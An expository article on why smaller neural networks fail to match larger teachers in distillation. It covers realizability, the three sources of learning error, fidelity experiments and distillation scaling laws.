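# Capacity gaps when smaller models imitate, distill or predict larger ones

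## Realizability, distillation and the three sources of error

Engineers often train a small neural network to copy a larger one because the small network needs less memory and computation. The copy usually differs from the original. A network that has to predict what a stronger network will do has a similar task, and it is often wrong. Both cases are controllable versions of an older problem in learning theory and game theory, in which a learner may have to model a world that contains other learners, some as complicated as itself. Can a learner model such a world correctly, and what can we learn about this from experiments with small and large networks?

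### Hypothesis classes and realizability

A learner chooses from a limited set of rules, which the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) calls the hypothesis class, H. In the book's running example, a newcomer to an island judges from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. The newcomer considers only rules that draw a rectangle in the plane of those two features and predict that papayas inside it are tasty, so the hypothesis class is the set of these rectangles. For a neural network of fixed design, the class is every function that some setting of the weights produces. For an agent that models its surroundings, it is every world-model the agent can end up with.

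L(h) is the probability that a rule h mislabels a fresh example. A learning problem is realizable if the set of candidate rules H contains some h* with L(h*) = 0, meaning that the true rule is among the candidates. (Where outcomes are partly random, the matching condition is that H contains the true probabilities.) If the problem is realizable and H is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H that fits all the training examples has error at most ε, provided the number of independent examples m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε. This holds because a rule with error above ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm), which is at most δ for the stated m.

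The textbook mentions the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can implement. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives about 70 billion examples. That number is large, but it applies to any true function that such a program can implement.

This result no longer holds if every rule in the class makes some errors. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rectangle can classify both correctly. A weaker guarantee, called agnostic learnability, still applies. With high probability, the learner returns a rule h with L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε, where the minimum is over all rules h′ in the class. This doesn't limit the error of the best rule itself, so if the best rectangle misjudges 20% of papayas, a learner that misjudges 21% satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.01.

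A Bayesian learner, which spreads prior probability over its hypotheses and updates it as evidence arrives, has a similar guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines realizability for this setting as the true environment having nonzero probability in the prior. Game theorists call this a prior with a grain of truth. The learner's surprise at an event to which it gave probability p is ln(1/p), measured in nats. A learner that gives hypothesis h the prior weight π(h) assigns any history at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns it, so its total surprise exceeds that of h by at most ln(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, this limit is 6.9 nats over a history of any length. The bound holds whether or not any hypothesis is true.

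A best-in-class guarantee covers predictive accuracy and little else. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever between hypotheses, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong. They also find that the existing optimality results for the *actions* of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, assume realizability. A best-in-class guarantee is more adequate for a learner that only forecasts than for one that has to act on its model. Researchers dispute whether realizability is available at all to a learner among equals. An agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a hypothesis class with a grain of truth for such agents using an oracle, an idealised source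 of answers that ordinary programs cannot compute.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization

A learner can also fail when the truth is in its class, or do worse than the best member when it is not. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate the causes by comparing four predictors. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_H the best one in the class, f_n the class member that fits the n training examples best, and f̃ the predictor that the training run actually returns. With E(f) for the expected error of f on new data, the excess error splits exactly:

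E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f_H) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_H)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which even the best member of the class would make. The next is the estimation error, which arises because the learner sees a sample and not the whole distribution. The last is the optimization error, which arises because training stops short of the best fit, or gets stuck. (The authors average each bracket over random training samples.)

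The three errors have different remedies. A larger class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, since more rules can fit the same sample by chance. More examples lower the estimation error. Longer or better training lowers the optimization error but takes more computing time. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is limited, a crude optimizer can beat an accurate one by getting through more examples.

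Current theory keeps the same split with slightly different definitions. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures optimization error on the training sample, where it cannot be negative. In Bottou and Bousquet's version it can be negative, if stopping early happens to help on new data. The review describes a large body of work that assumes the optimization error is zero. The complete analyses it presents, which bound all three errors together, rely on a specially structured network and a particular training algorithm. A theorem that a network of some size *can* represent a function therefore concerns only approximation error. For most practical networks, only experiments can show whether ordinary training will find the right weights.

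### How distillation works

In distillation, a large network (the teacher) supplies the training targets for a smaller one (the student). The idea goes back to *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006), which compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models. Many of the most accurate models at the time were ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large for hand-held devices and too slow for very large test sets. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. It treats a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular weights, so a network with a quite different architecture can learn it.

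The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of inputs. They need no correct labels, because the teacher will provide the targets.
2. Run the teacher on each input. It produces a raw score, or logit, v_i for every possible answer i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(v_i/T) / Σ_j exp(v_j/T). The number T is the temperature.
3. Run the student on the same input and convert its logits z_i into probabilities q_i at the same temperature.
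4. Compute the distillation loss, −T² Σ_i p_i ln q_i, and adjust the student's weights to lower it.
5. After training, use the student at T = 1.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a correct label does. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than it gives to a carrot, and such ratios reflect how the teacher generalizes. At T = 1 the small probabilities barely affect the loss. A higher temperature enlarges them: T = 2 turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² in the loss compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures the procedure becomes equivalent to minimizing the squared difference between the two networks'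 logits, provided each set of logits is centred on zero. Caruana's group had already used that squared difference as a training target.

Many distillation runs include the ordinary loss on correct labels. Researchers who want to study copying leave that loss out, so that any resemblance between student and teacher has to come from the teacher.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained with strong measures against overfitting, made 67 errors on the test images. A network with 800 units per layer, trained without those measures, made 146. When this smaller network, the student, also trained on the soft probabilities of the larger one, the teacher, at T = 20, it made 74. Reduced overfitting could explain some of that improvement, since the 146-error network had no protection against it, but another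 of their experiments shows that it can't explain everything. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted a single bias term. They tuned that adjustment on the same test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, reducing overfitting could not have taught the student the shape of a digit it had never seen, so the information must have come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

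### Why the loss measures distance from the teacher

The KL divergence from teacher to student is KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i). It is the average extra surprise, in nats, of a reader who expects the student's probabilities while outcomes follow the teacher's. At T = 1 the distillation loss splits into two parts:

−Σ_i p_i ln q_i = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i + KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. Any change to the student that lowers the loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, and the loss is smallest exactly when q equals p.

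A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). In this example, only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher p | Student q | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

The divergence is about 0.027 nats, which equals the loss, 0.829, minus the teacher's entropy, 0.802. At T = 1 the gradient with respect to each of the student's logits is q − p, so the next training step raises the logit of A, lowers that of B and leaves that of C unchanged. Training on the correct label "A" would instead push the student's probability for A past 0.7 towards 1.

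Both models rank A first, so a test that compared only their top choices would show perfect agreement. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses both top-choice agreement and average KL divergence to measure fidelity, which is how closely a student matches its teacher. It treats fidelity separately from how well the student does the task. Small divergences also add up. At an average gap of 0.027 nats per token, a 1,000-token text written by the teacher is typically several hundred billion times less probable under the student than under the teacher.

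At temperatures other than 1, the same identity holds for the softened probabilities, apart from the factor T². A student that matched the softened probabilities exactly would also match the ordinary ones, but if it can't, the temperature determines which discrepancies weigh most. When Hinton and colleagues cut their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled language models on a much larger scale in *Distillation Scaling Laws* and got their best students at T = 1.

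The 0.027 nats could be approximation error, because a small student has to use the same weights for every context, and correcting its output here may make it worse elsewhere. If this were the only context that mattered, even a tiny network could output 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gap could also be estimation error, if the training inputs included nothing like this context. Distillation helps with this because the teacher can label as many inputs as needed, but the inputs still have to resemble those on which the student will be used. The third possibility is optimization error, where a better setting of the weights exists but training didn't find it. Stanton and colleagues consider much the same causes under the names of student capacity, identifiability and optimization.

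If student and teacher have the same design, the teacher's own weights are a perfect solution, so the problem is realizable and the approximation error is zero. With a larger teacher, all three errors are possible. This makes it harder to interpret the capacity gap, the finding that past some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the hypothesis class and the ability to optimize within it.

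### What "size" means

Whether one learner is as large as another depends on how size is measured. Experiments with neural networks usually count parameters, the adjustable weights. Busbridge and colleagues' models have between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

Theorists more often measure size by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces the learner's behaviour. The class of C++ programs of at most 10^9 bits limits size in this sense, and AIXI's prior favours shorter programs by giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Parameter count sets only an upper bound on description length. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can be described in 16 billion bits plus the code that runs it, but its shortest description may be far shorter. For example, if a random-number generator with a known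 seed had produced all the weights, a few lines of code would specify them.

Learners also differ in how many computing steps they take for each decision. A short program can print the digits of π but needs more and more steps as it goes on, while a table of stored answers is long but needs hardly any. Buciluǎ and colleagues already treated storage space and running time as separate requirements. With the same weights, a language model uses many times as many steps when it writes out a page of reasoning before answering as when it answers immediately.

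These senses diverge when one learner has to model another. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent smaller than the world could still contain the right model of it, such as the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The same can happen when an agent models a single neighbour. Suppose the agent has a copy of the neighbour's program, which is a hundred lines long. Its hypothesis about the neighbour is correct, and the description length is small enough to fit easily. But if the neighbour computes for an hour before each move and the agent has one second, the agent may still be unable to predict the next move.

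## Students that fail to match a teacher of their own size

In self-distillation, the student has exactly the same design as its teacher. The approximation error is then zero, so any difference between them must come from estimation or optimization error.

### Fidelity, accuracy and a control

Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity by average KL divergence and by top-choice agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student rank the same answer first. Neither measure uses the correct answers. Two networks that each classify 70% of images correctly can give the same answer on every image or on as few as 40%.

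Accuracy does limit how often two networks can agree, though, so higher agreement can be mistaken for better copying. Suppose three networks, trained independently, are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of the test inputs. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither was trained to copy it.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student by the same procedure on the outputs of a different, independently trained teacher, and compared that student with the first teacher. If both students match the first teacher about equally well, they agree with it because they are good at the task, not because one of them copied it. In their tests with groups of image classifiers as teachers, the control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

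### Where copying worked and where it failed

A student closely matched its teacher when both were LeNet-5, a small image network. The teacher trained on 200 MNIST digits and reached about 85% accuracy, so the student had many mistakes to copy. The student then trained on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set.

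The result was different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training set. Agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%. Estimation error could explain this if the student needed still more examples or different ones. Stanton and colleagues also tried many ways of altering the training images, this time with a group of five networks as the teacher. The best gave 86% test agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Photographs that the teacher had not trained on gave about 85%.

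The student also failed to match the teacher on the images it was trained on, which a shortage of training data can't explain. With 50,000 synthetic images, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on 95% of them. Under the heaviest image alterations, they agreed on only 60%.

To study this more closely, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20. They first replaced one type of layer, because it could make two networks with identical weights produce different outputs. After 300 passes through the training data, the student's predictions matched its teacher's on about 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, they matched on 83.3%. The longer runs also dropped a penalty on large weights, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain. Adam, a different training algorithm, did worse.

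They then changed the student's starting point. Training normally starts from random weights, but here they mixed in some of the trained teacher's weights:

starting weights = c × (teacher's weights) + (1 − c) × (random weights)

A larger c starts the student closer to the teacher's trained weights. With c at 0.25 or below, the student still copied the teacher poorly. At c = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%, and it stayed there for larger values. Plots of the loss around these weights show that students that started far from the teacher settled in a separate, worse valley, while those that started close enough ended in the teacher's valley. Starting students from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not help. Their test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students with unrelated starting weights.

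This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the failure comes from optimization. The failed and successful runs used the same network, loss and training images, and differed only in their starting point. If the student had been too small to represent the teacher's rule, no starting point could have helped. The experiment doesn't offer a remedy, however, because the successful starting point already contains more than a third of the solution.

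Enlarging the student made little difference. Stanton and colleagues gave some students far more layers than their teachers and report that this raised test agreement by 2 to 3 percentage points. Elsewhere, they report only a gain in accuracy for the step from 56 to 110 layers. If capacity had been the main obstacle, a larger student should have helped much more. More complex teachers were also easier to copy. On ImageNet photographs, students agreed with a single teacher network on 85.5% of test images and with the average of five networks on 88.4%. Averaging may smooth out the probabilities of unlikely answers, which would make them easier to match.

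### Why a worse copy can be more accurate

A perfect copy of a teacher makes the same mistakes and has the same accuracy, so a student can outperform its teacher only by copying it imperfectly. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues reported in *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) that self-distilled students can outperform their teachers, and Stanton and colleagues found the same with ResNet-56. Their student was more accurate than its teacher when trained on few images, but lost that advantage as more images made it a closer copy.

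In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in these failures. They tested students that had the same design as their teachers, on both images and text. The text models were versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, adapted for classification.

| Task | Network | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
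| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% of training labels wrong | ResNet-56 | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | RoBERTa-Small | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | RoBERTa-Medium | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | RoBERTa-Small | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The advantage mostly disappears for text. In six such tests with RoBERTa, accuracy rose once, stayed the same once and fell four times.

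The students nevertheless differed from their teachers systematically. In all the image settings, the student tended to be even less sure than the teacher when the teacher was unsure. In most of the text settings, the student was more confident than the teacher when the teacher was confident. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this exaggeration to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary a lot than along those in which they vary little.

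For linear regression they prove the effect. Let λ measure how much the inputs vary along some direction. After training for a time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the full weight along it. A student that trains for time t on the outputs of a teacher that stopped at time T learns a fraction of what was already a fraction:

(1 − e^(−λt)) × (1 − e^(−λT))

For example, suppose a strong direction has λ = 1, a weak one has λ = 0.1, and both models train for 3 units of time. The teacher learns 95% of the full weight along the strong direction and 26% along the weak one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. Stopping the teacher earlier would not give the same model, because by the time the teacher reached 90% on the strong direction, it had already reached 21% on the weak one.

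Wrong labels mostly affect the weak directions, so a student that learns less along them picks up fewer labelling errors. In the CIFAR-100 test with corrupted labels, the student was even less confident than the teacher on the mislabelled images, and it gained about 3 points of accuracy. Learning less along the weak directions does harm when they contain something useful that the teacher has only partly learned. When a teacher had fitted only half of its training set, self-distillation made the student worse.

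Stopping early is thus an optimization error if the goal is to match the teacher, though it sometimes makes the student better at predicting the correct label. But it can't fully explain the low fidelity. In the linear model, a student that trains long enough becomes an exact copy of its teacher, whereas the ResNet-20 student was still far from its teacher after 5,000 passes. Stanton and colleagues also found that when the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any student trained alone, students that copied it more closely were generally more accurate.

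### Measurements since 2021

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is the largest recent study of fidelity, with over 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. In its self-distillation tests, every student started with the same architecture and weights as its teacher. One control was a network trained independently from the same starting weights, on the same data in a different order. The other used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal ones for every class, so that there was nothing to copy. The table shows the share of test inputs on which each network's top answer differed from the teacher's.

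| Task | Independent network | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary teacher | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| City sounds | 19.2% | 18.0% |

Compared with independent training, distillation removed less than a third of the disagreement in the best of these cases and almost none in the worst. The two TinyImageNet rows suggest one reason. The ordinary teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with near certainty, so its probabilities on those images contained little beyond the correct labels. The other teacher was right on 84% of its training images, and its probabilities gave the student more to copy. These tests also gave the correct labels a weight of 10% in the loss, so an exact copy was not quite the best solution, and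 students trained on the teacher alone might have come somewhat closer to matching it. In several tests, the equal-probability control was more accurate than any distilled student, so an accuracy gain is not evidence of copying.

The students disproportionately copied the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was trained on altered images, agreement on its wrong answers was about 12 percentage points higher than in the controls, a far larger increase than for its right answers. Part of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since competent networks already agree on most of the inputs that the teacher gets right. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found a similar effect in particle physics, in networks that classify the sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's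 mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background event, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Students therefore pick up something specific to their teacher, even when they are far from exact copies.

The 2021 finding also holds for text classifiers. Stanton and colleagues' film-review classifiers agreed with a teacher of the same design on 86.5% of reviews, although only two answers were possible, and Nagarajan and colleagues' RoBERTa students deviated clearly from their teachers. There is less evidence for models that generate text. Mason-Williams and colleagues included two very small GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare, and report that students copied the teacher more than in their image experiments, again with a bias towards the teacher's errors.

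For larger language models, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an accurate student may still disagree with its teacher. It notes that most such checks compare only next-token predictions, and it examines whole responses instead. In contrast, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) found that a distilled reasoning model and its teacher gave similar probabilities to the same sentences, with the closest match on sentences the student had written. Agreement on the student's own sentences is a lenient test, because the student can still give far too little probability to things the teacher would write, an error that the KL divergence from teacher to student penalises.

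Generative language models probably copy their teachers better than image classifiers do, but still imperfectly. A test as well controlled as the one with ResNet-20 would use a large language model as the teacher and a student of identical design, leave out the correct labels, and measure how far the student diverges from the teacher on the training text.

### Separating a weak student from a wrong teacher

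In practice most people who distil a model care about the task and not about the teacher, and the teacher may be wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a model with three parties: a true rule t₀, a teacher t and a student s. Each of them turns an input into a number. The copying error is half the average of (t − s)², and distillation minimizes it. The true error is half the average of (t₀ − s)². The gap Δ is the true error minus the copying error, and a line of algebra gives

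Δ = ½ · average of (t₀ − t)² + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s)

The first term is the teacher's error. The second depends on whether the student deviates from the teacher towards the truth or away from it. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the second term is zero and Δ equals the teacher's error. Three cases with a single input show how the quantities behave.

| Case | Truth | Teacher | Student | Copying error | True error | Δ |
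|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct teacher, poor copy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wrong teacher, perfect copy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Wrong teacher, student strays towards the truth | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |

Judged only by its distillation loss, a student that perfectly copies a wrong teacher looks like a complete success. Hara and Hino prove a stronger version of this for small networks with one hidden layer. In their model, the true rule depends on a hidden factor, of strength δ, that the teacher leaves out. The student's updates depend only on t − s, the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs, which doesn't involve the factor. Training, including the distillation loss at every moment, is therefore identical for every δ. The true error, however, rises steadily with δ, and more steeply when the true rule has more hidden units.

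In Hara and Hino's simulations, when the teacher and the true rule had 12 units each, a student with a single hidden unit had a copying error of about 0.34, while large students had a copying error of about 0.09. Raising δ from 0 to 0.15 left all these figures unchanged, but for the 12-unit rule it opened a gap of about 0.27 between true error and copying error, which hardly depended on the student's size. Based on this, they recommend improving the teacher when the copying error is small but Δ is large, and enlarging the student when the copying error is large but Δ is small.

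Computing Δ requires the true rule, or enough correct labels to stand in for it. Even then, a small Δ does not prove that the teacher is right, because the student's deviation can cancel the teacher's error, as it does in the last row of the table. The same happens in Hara and Hino's model at δ = 0. Under the simplifications they use, Δ is zero even though the teacher differs from the true rule in the details of individual units. They contrast their result with linear models that Miyoshi and Okada studied in 2006, in which a student could do better than its teacher because the teacher's errors were random. This fits what Nagarajan and colleagues found with corrupted labels. A student can smooth away some of a teacher's noise, but it cannot recover a factor that never appears in the teacher's outputs.

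The advice to enlarge the student is less secure. The ResNet-20 student would also have a large copying error and a small Δ if its task were simply to reproduce the teacher's answers. The teacher would then be the true rule, Δ would be zero by definition, and Hara and Hino's diagnosis would be that the student is too small. Yet the student had enough capacity, and students with far more layers than the networks they copied came only slightly closer. Hara and Hino's three quantities can distinguish a bad teacher from a bad copy, but they can't show whether the copy is bad because the student is too small or because training failed.

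An observed gap between student and teacher does not by itself show that the teacher's function lies outside the student's hypothesis class. The ResNet-20 student could have represented its teacher's function exactly, but after ordinary training it still disagreed with the teacher on about a fifth of its training images. Showing that the function is outside the class requires a proof that even the best member of the class makes errors. When the student is smaller than its teacher, this may be the case, and the measured gap may then combine approximation error with the optimization error that appears even between models of equal size.

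## When a better teacher makes a worse student

People usually distil a network to train a student smaller than its teacher. Beyond some point, improving the teacher often makes a student of fixed size and training budget worse. A common explanation for this capacity gap is that the small network cannot represent what the large one has learned, which would make the gap an effect of approximation error.

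Two measurements help test that explanation, and they can move in opposite directions. The loss against data is the average negative log probability the student assigns to each token of real text, in nats. The KL divergence from the teacher depends only on the two models' probabilities. Suppose that in some context the next token is A 90% of the time and B otherwise.

| | Teacher's probability for A | Student's probability for A | KL divergence from teacher | Student's loss against data |
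|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.551 |
| Strong teacher | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.398 |

The strong teacher's student matches its teacher less closely than the weak teacher's student does, but it predicts better. A growing KL divergence between teacher and student is therefore not enough to show a capacity gap. A capacity gap exists only if the student's prediction error, shown in the last column, starts to rise as the teacher improves.

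### Image classifiers

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained the same student, an 18-layer ResNet, with several teachers on ImageNet photographs.

| Teacher | Student's test error | Teacher's own test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct labels only) | 30.24% | – |
| 18-layer ResNet | 30.57% | 30.24% |
| 34-layer ResNet | 30.79% | 26.70% |
| 50-layer ResNet | 30.95% | 23.85% |

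The differences between the students are small, but stronger teachers produced worse students, and all three students did worse than the one trained without a teacher. The harm came late in training. When Cho and Hariharan dropped the distillation loss partway through and finished on the correct labels alone, all three students beat the one without a teacher, with errors between 29.01% and 29.35%. The student of the weakest teacher was still the best of the three.

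They considered whether the student copied the large teacher well but gained nothing from it, or couldn't copy it. To find out, they counted how often student and teacher gave different answers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A narrow 16-layer student disagreed with a teacher three times as wide on 6.32% of test images, and with a teacher eight times as wide on 7.01%. They concluded that the student can't represent the large teacher's solution.

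Their figures for the training images make this less certain, because the same student disagreed with the narrower teacher on 1.70% of those images and with the widest on 1.69%. A student too small to represent the widest teacher's function should have disagreed with it more on these images too. The loss also included the correct labels, which may have hidden a difference by pulling both networks towards the same answers. Still, the extra disagreement appeared mainly on new images, where estimation error also plays a part.

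Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2020 to close the gap by distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, and then distilling the assistant into the student. Cho and Hariharan had already tried a similar chain and got almost exactly the same result as when they distilled the large network directly into the small one. They did get a better student when they stopped the teacher's training early. A teacher stopped early has as many weights as a fully trained one, so the number of weights can't be what makes a teacher unsuitable.

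Another account is that a large teacher shows its student smaller differences between the wrong answers. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared the softened probabilities that small and large image classifiers give to wrong answers. The networks ranked the wrong answers in much the same order. For a picture of a maple, for example, they all gave oak and willow higher probabilities than palm. But the large networks gave the wrong answers more nearly equal probabilities. Within groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, the standard deviation of the probabilities was 0.025 for a small ResNet and 0.008 for the largest network.

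If this is the cause, it should be possible to repair the large teacher without changing the student. Li and colleagues did so by applying a higher temperature to the correct answer than to the wrong ones, and choosing the temperatures separately for each image. They report average accuracies over twelve combinations of student and dataset:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 60.5% |
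| Small teacher | 62.5% |
| Large teacher | 61.6% |
| Large teacher with an assistant | 61.9% |
| Large teacher with adjusted temperatures | 64.0% |

In this comparison, assistants recovered about a third of what the student lost by having the larger teacher. They helped all three students on CIFAR-100 and slightly hurt all three on a set of bird photographs. Adjusting the temperatures recovered more than the student had lost.

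Guo, Chen and colleagues had earlier blamed the large teacher's overconfidence in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020). They rescaled both networks' logits to a common length so that the student no longer had to match the teacher's confidence. With a ResNet50 teacher, their ResNet18 student reached 73.0% on ImageNet, about 4 points higher than Cho and Hariharan's student with the same pair of networks, although the two groups' training procedures also differed in other ways.

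In both of these studies, a student of the same size learned more from a large teacher once the targets changed. The student could therefore already represent a more accurate classifier, and something else had kept it from learning one.

Beyer and colleagues argued in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (2022) that distillation works best when the student trains for very many passes and sees each image cropped and altered exactly as the teacher sees it. If they are right, part of the gap comes from training that was too short or gave the two networks different inputs. Busbridge and colleagues reached a different conclusion for language models. Their students always saw the same text as their teachers and improved with longer distillation, but ordinary training on real text eventually gave better results unless the teacher was the right one for the student. Busbridge's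 group is unsure why the findings differ, but it worked with text, a large vocabulary and little repetition, whereas Beyer's group worked with images, few classes and many repetitions.

### Distilling language models at scale

Busbridge and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. They trained one family of language models, the largest almost 90 times the size of the smallest, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on a part of the text the teacher had not trained on.

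To separate the effects of the teacher from those of the student, they combined several sets of runs:

- Six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained students of many sizes under four computing budgets.
- Students of four fixed sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, learned from teachers that divided a given computing budget differently between size and training data.
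- Ten teachers, each with about 20 training tokens per parameter, trained students of five sizes, each on at least four amounts of text.

The last set shows the capacity gap. For a given student and amount of text, the student's loss against data first fell as the teacher improved, then levelled off and rose. Its KL divergence from the teacher rose with the teacher's quality in every case, so the student matched the teacher less closely even where better teachers still improved its text prediction.

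Busbridge and colleagues examined where a student of 198 million parameters diverged from its teachers. The student's confidence matched real text well, since tokens it gave a probability of about 70% were correct about 70% of the time. It matched the teacher worst where the teacher was most confident, and the mismatch grew with the teacher's size. This may be because the large teacher could predict the next token, while the student lacked the same knowledge and had to spread its probability over more tokens. More training text brought the student's confidence closer to the teacher's, so part of the mismatch was not due to size.

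The runs with teachers of different shapes matter for what "capacity" means, because a teacher can reach a given loss by being large or by training for a long time. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted the student's loss against the teacher's, the results for teachers of all sizes fell on one smooth curve. It made no visible difference to the student whether the teacher was small with long training or large with short training, provided that both predicted text equally well.

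This is why they describe the gap as a difference in *learning capacity*, not just in parameter count. This explanation also fits the early-stopped image classifiers, which became better teachers while keeping all their weights. But the language models they tested all had the same basic design and trained on the same source of text, so the result doesn't show that two teachers with different designs or training data would be interchangeable whenever their losses match.

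### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. For ordinary training on real text, Busbridge and colleagues use

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E, estimated at 1.22 nats per token, is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. The rest of the loss shrinks as N and D grow.

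For a student with N_S parameters that trains on D_S tokens from a teacher with loss L_T, the predicted loss L_S is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

Everything after the first L_T is how far the student falls short of its teacher on real text, expressed as a product of three factors.

The last factor describes the student. It has the same form as in the ordinary law, with its own constants, and it shrinks as the student has more parameters or trains on more text.

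The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls. The better the teacher, the further the student falls short of it.

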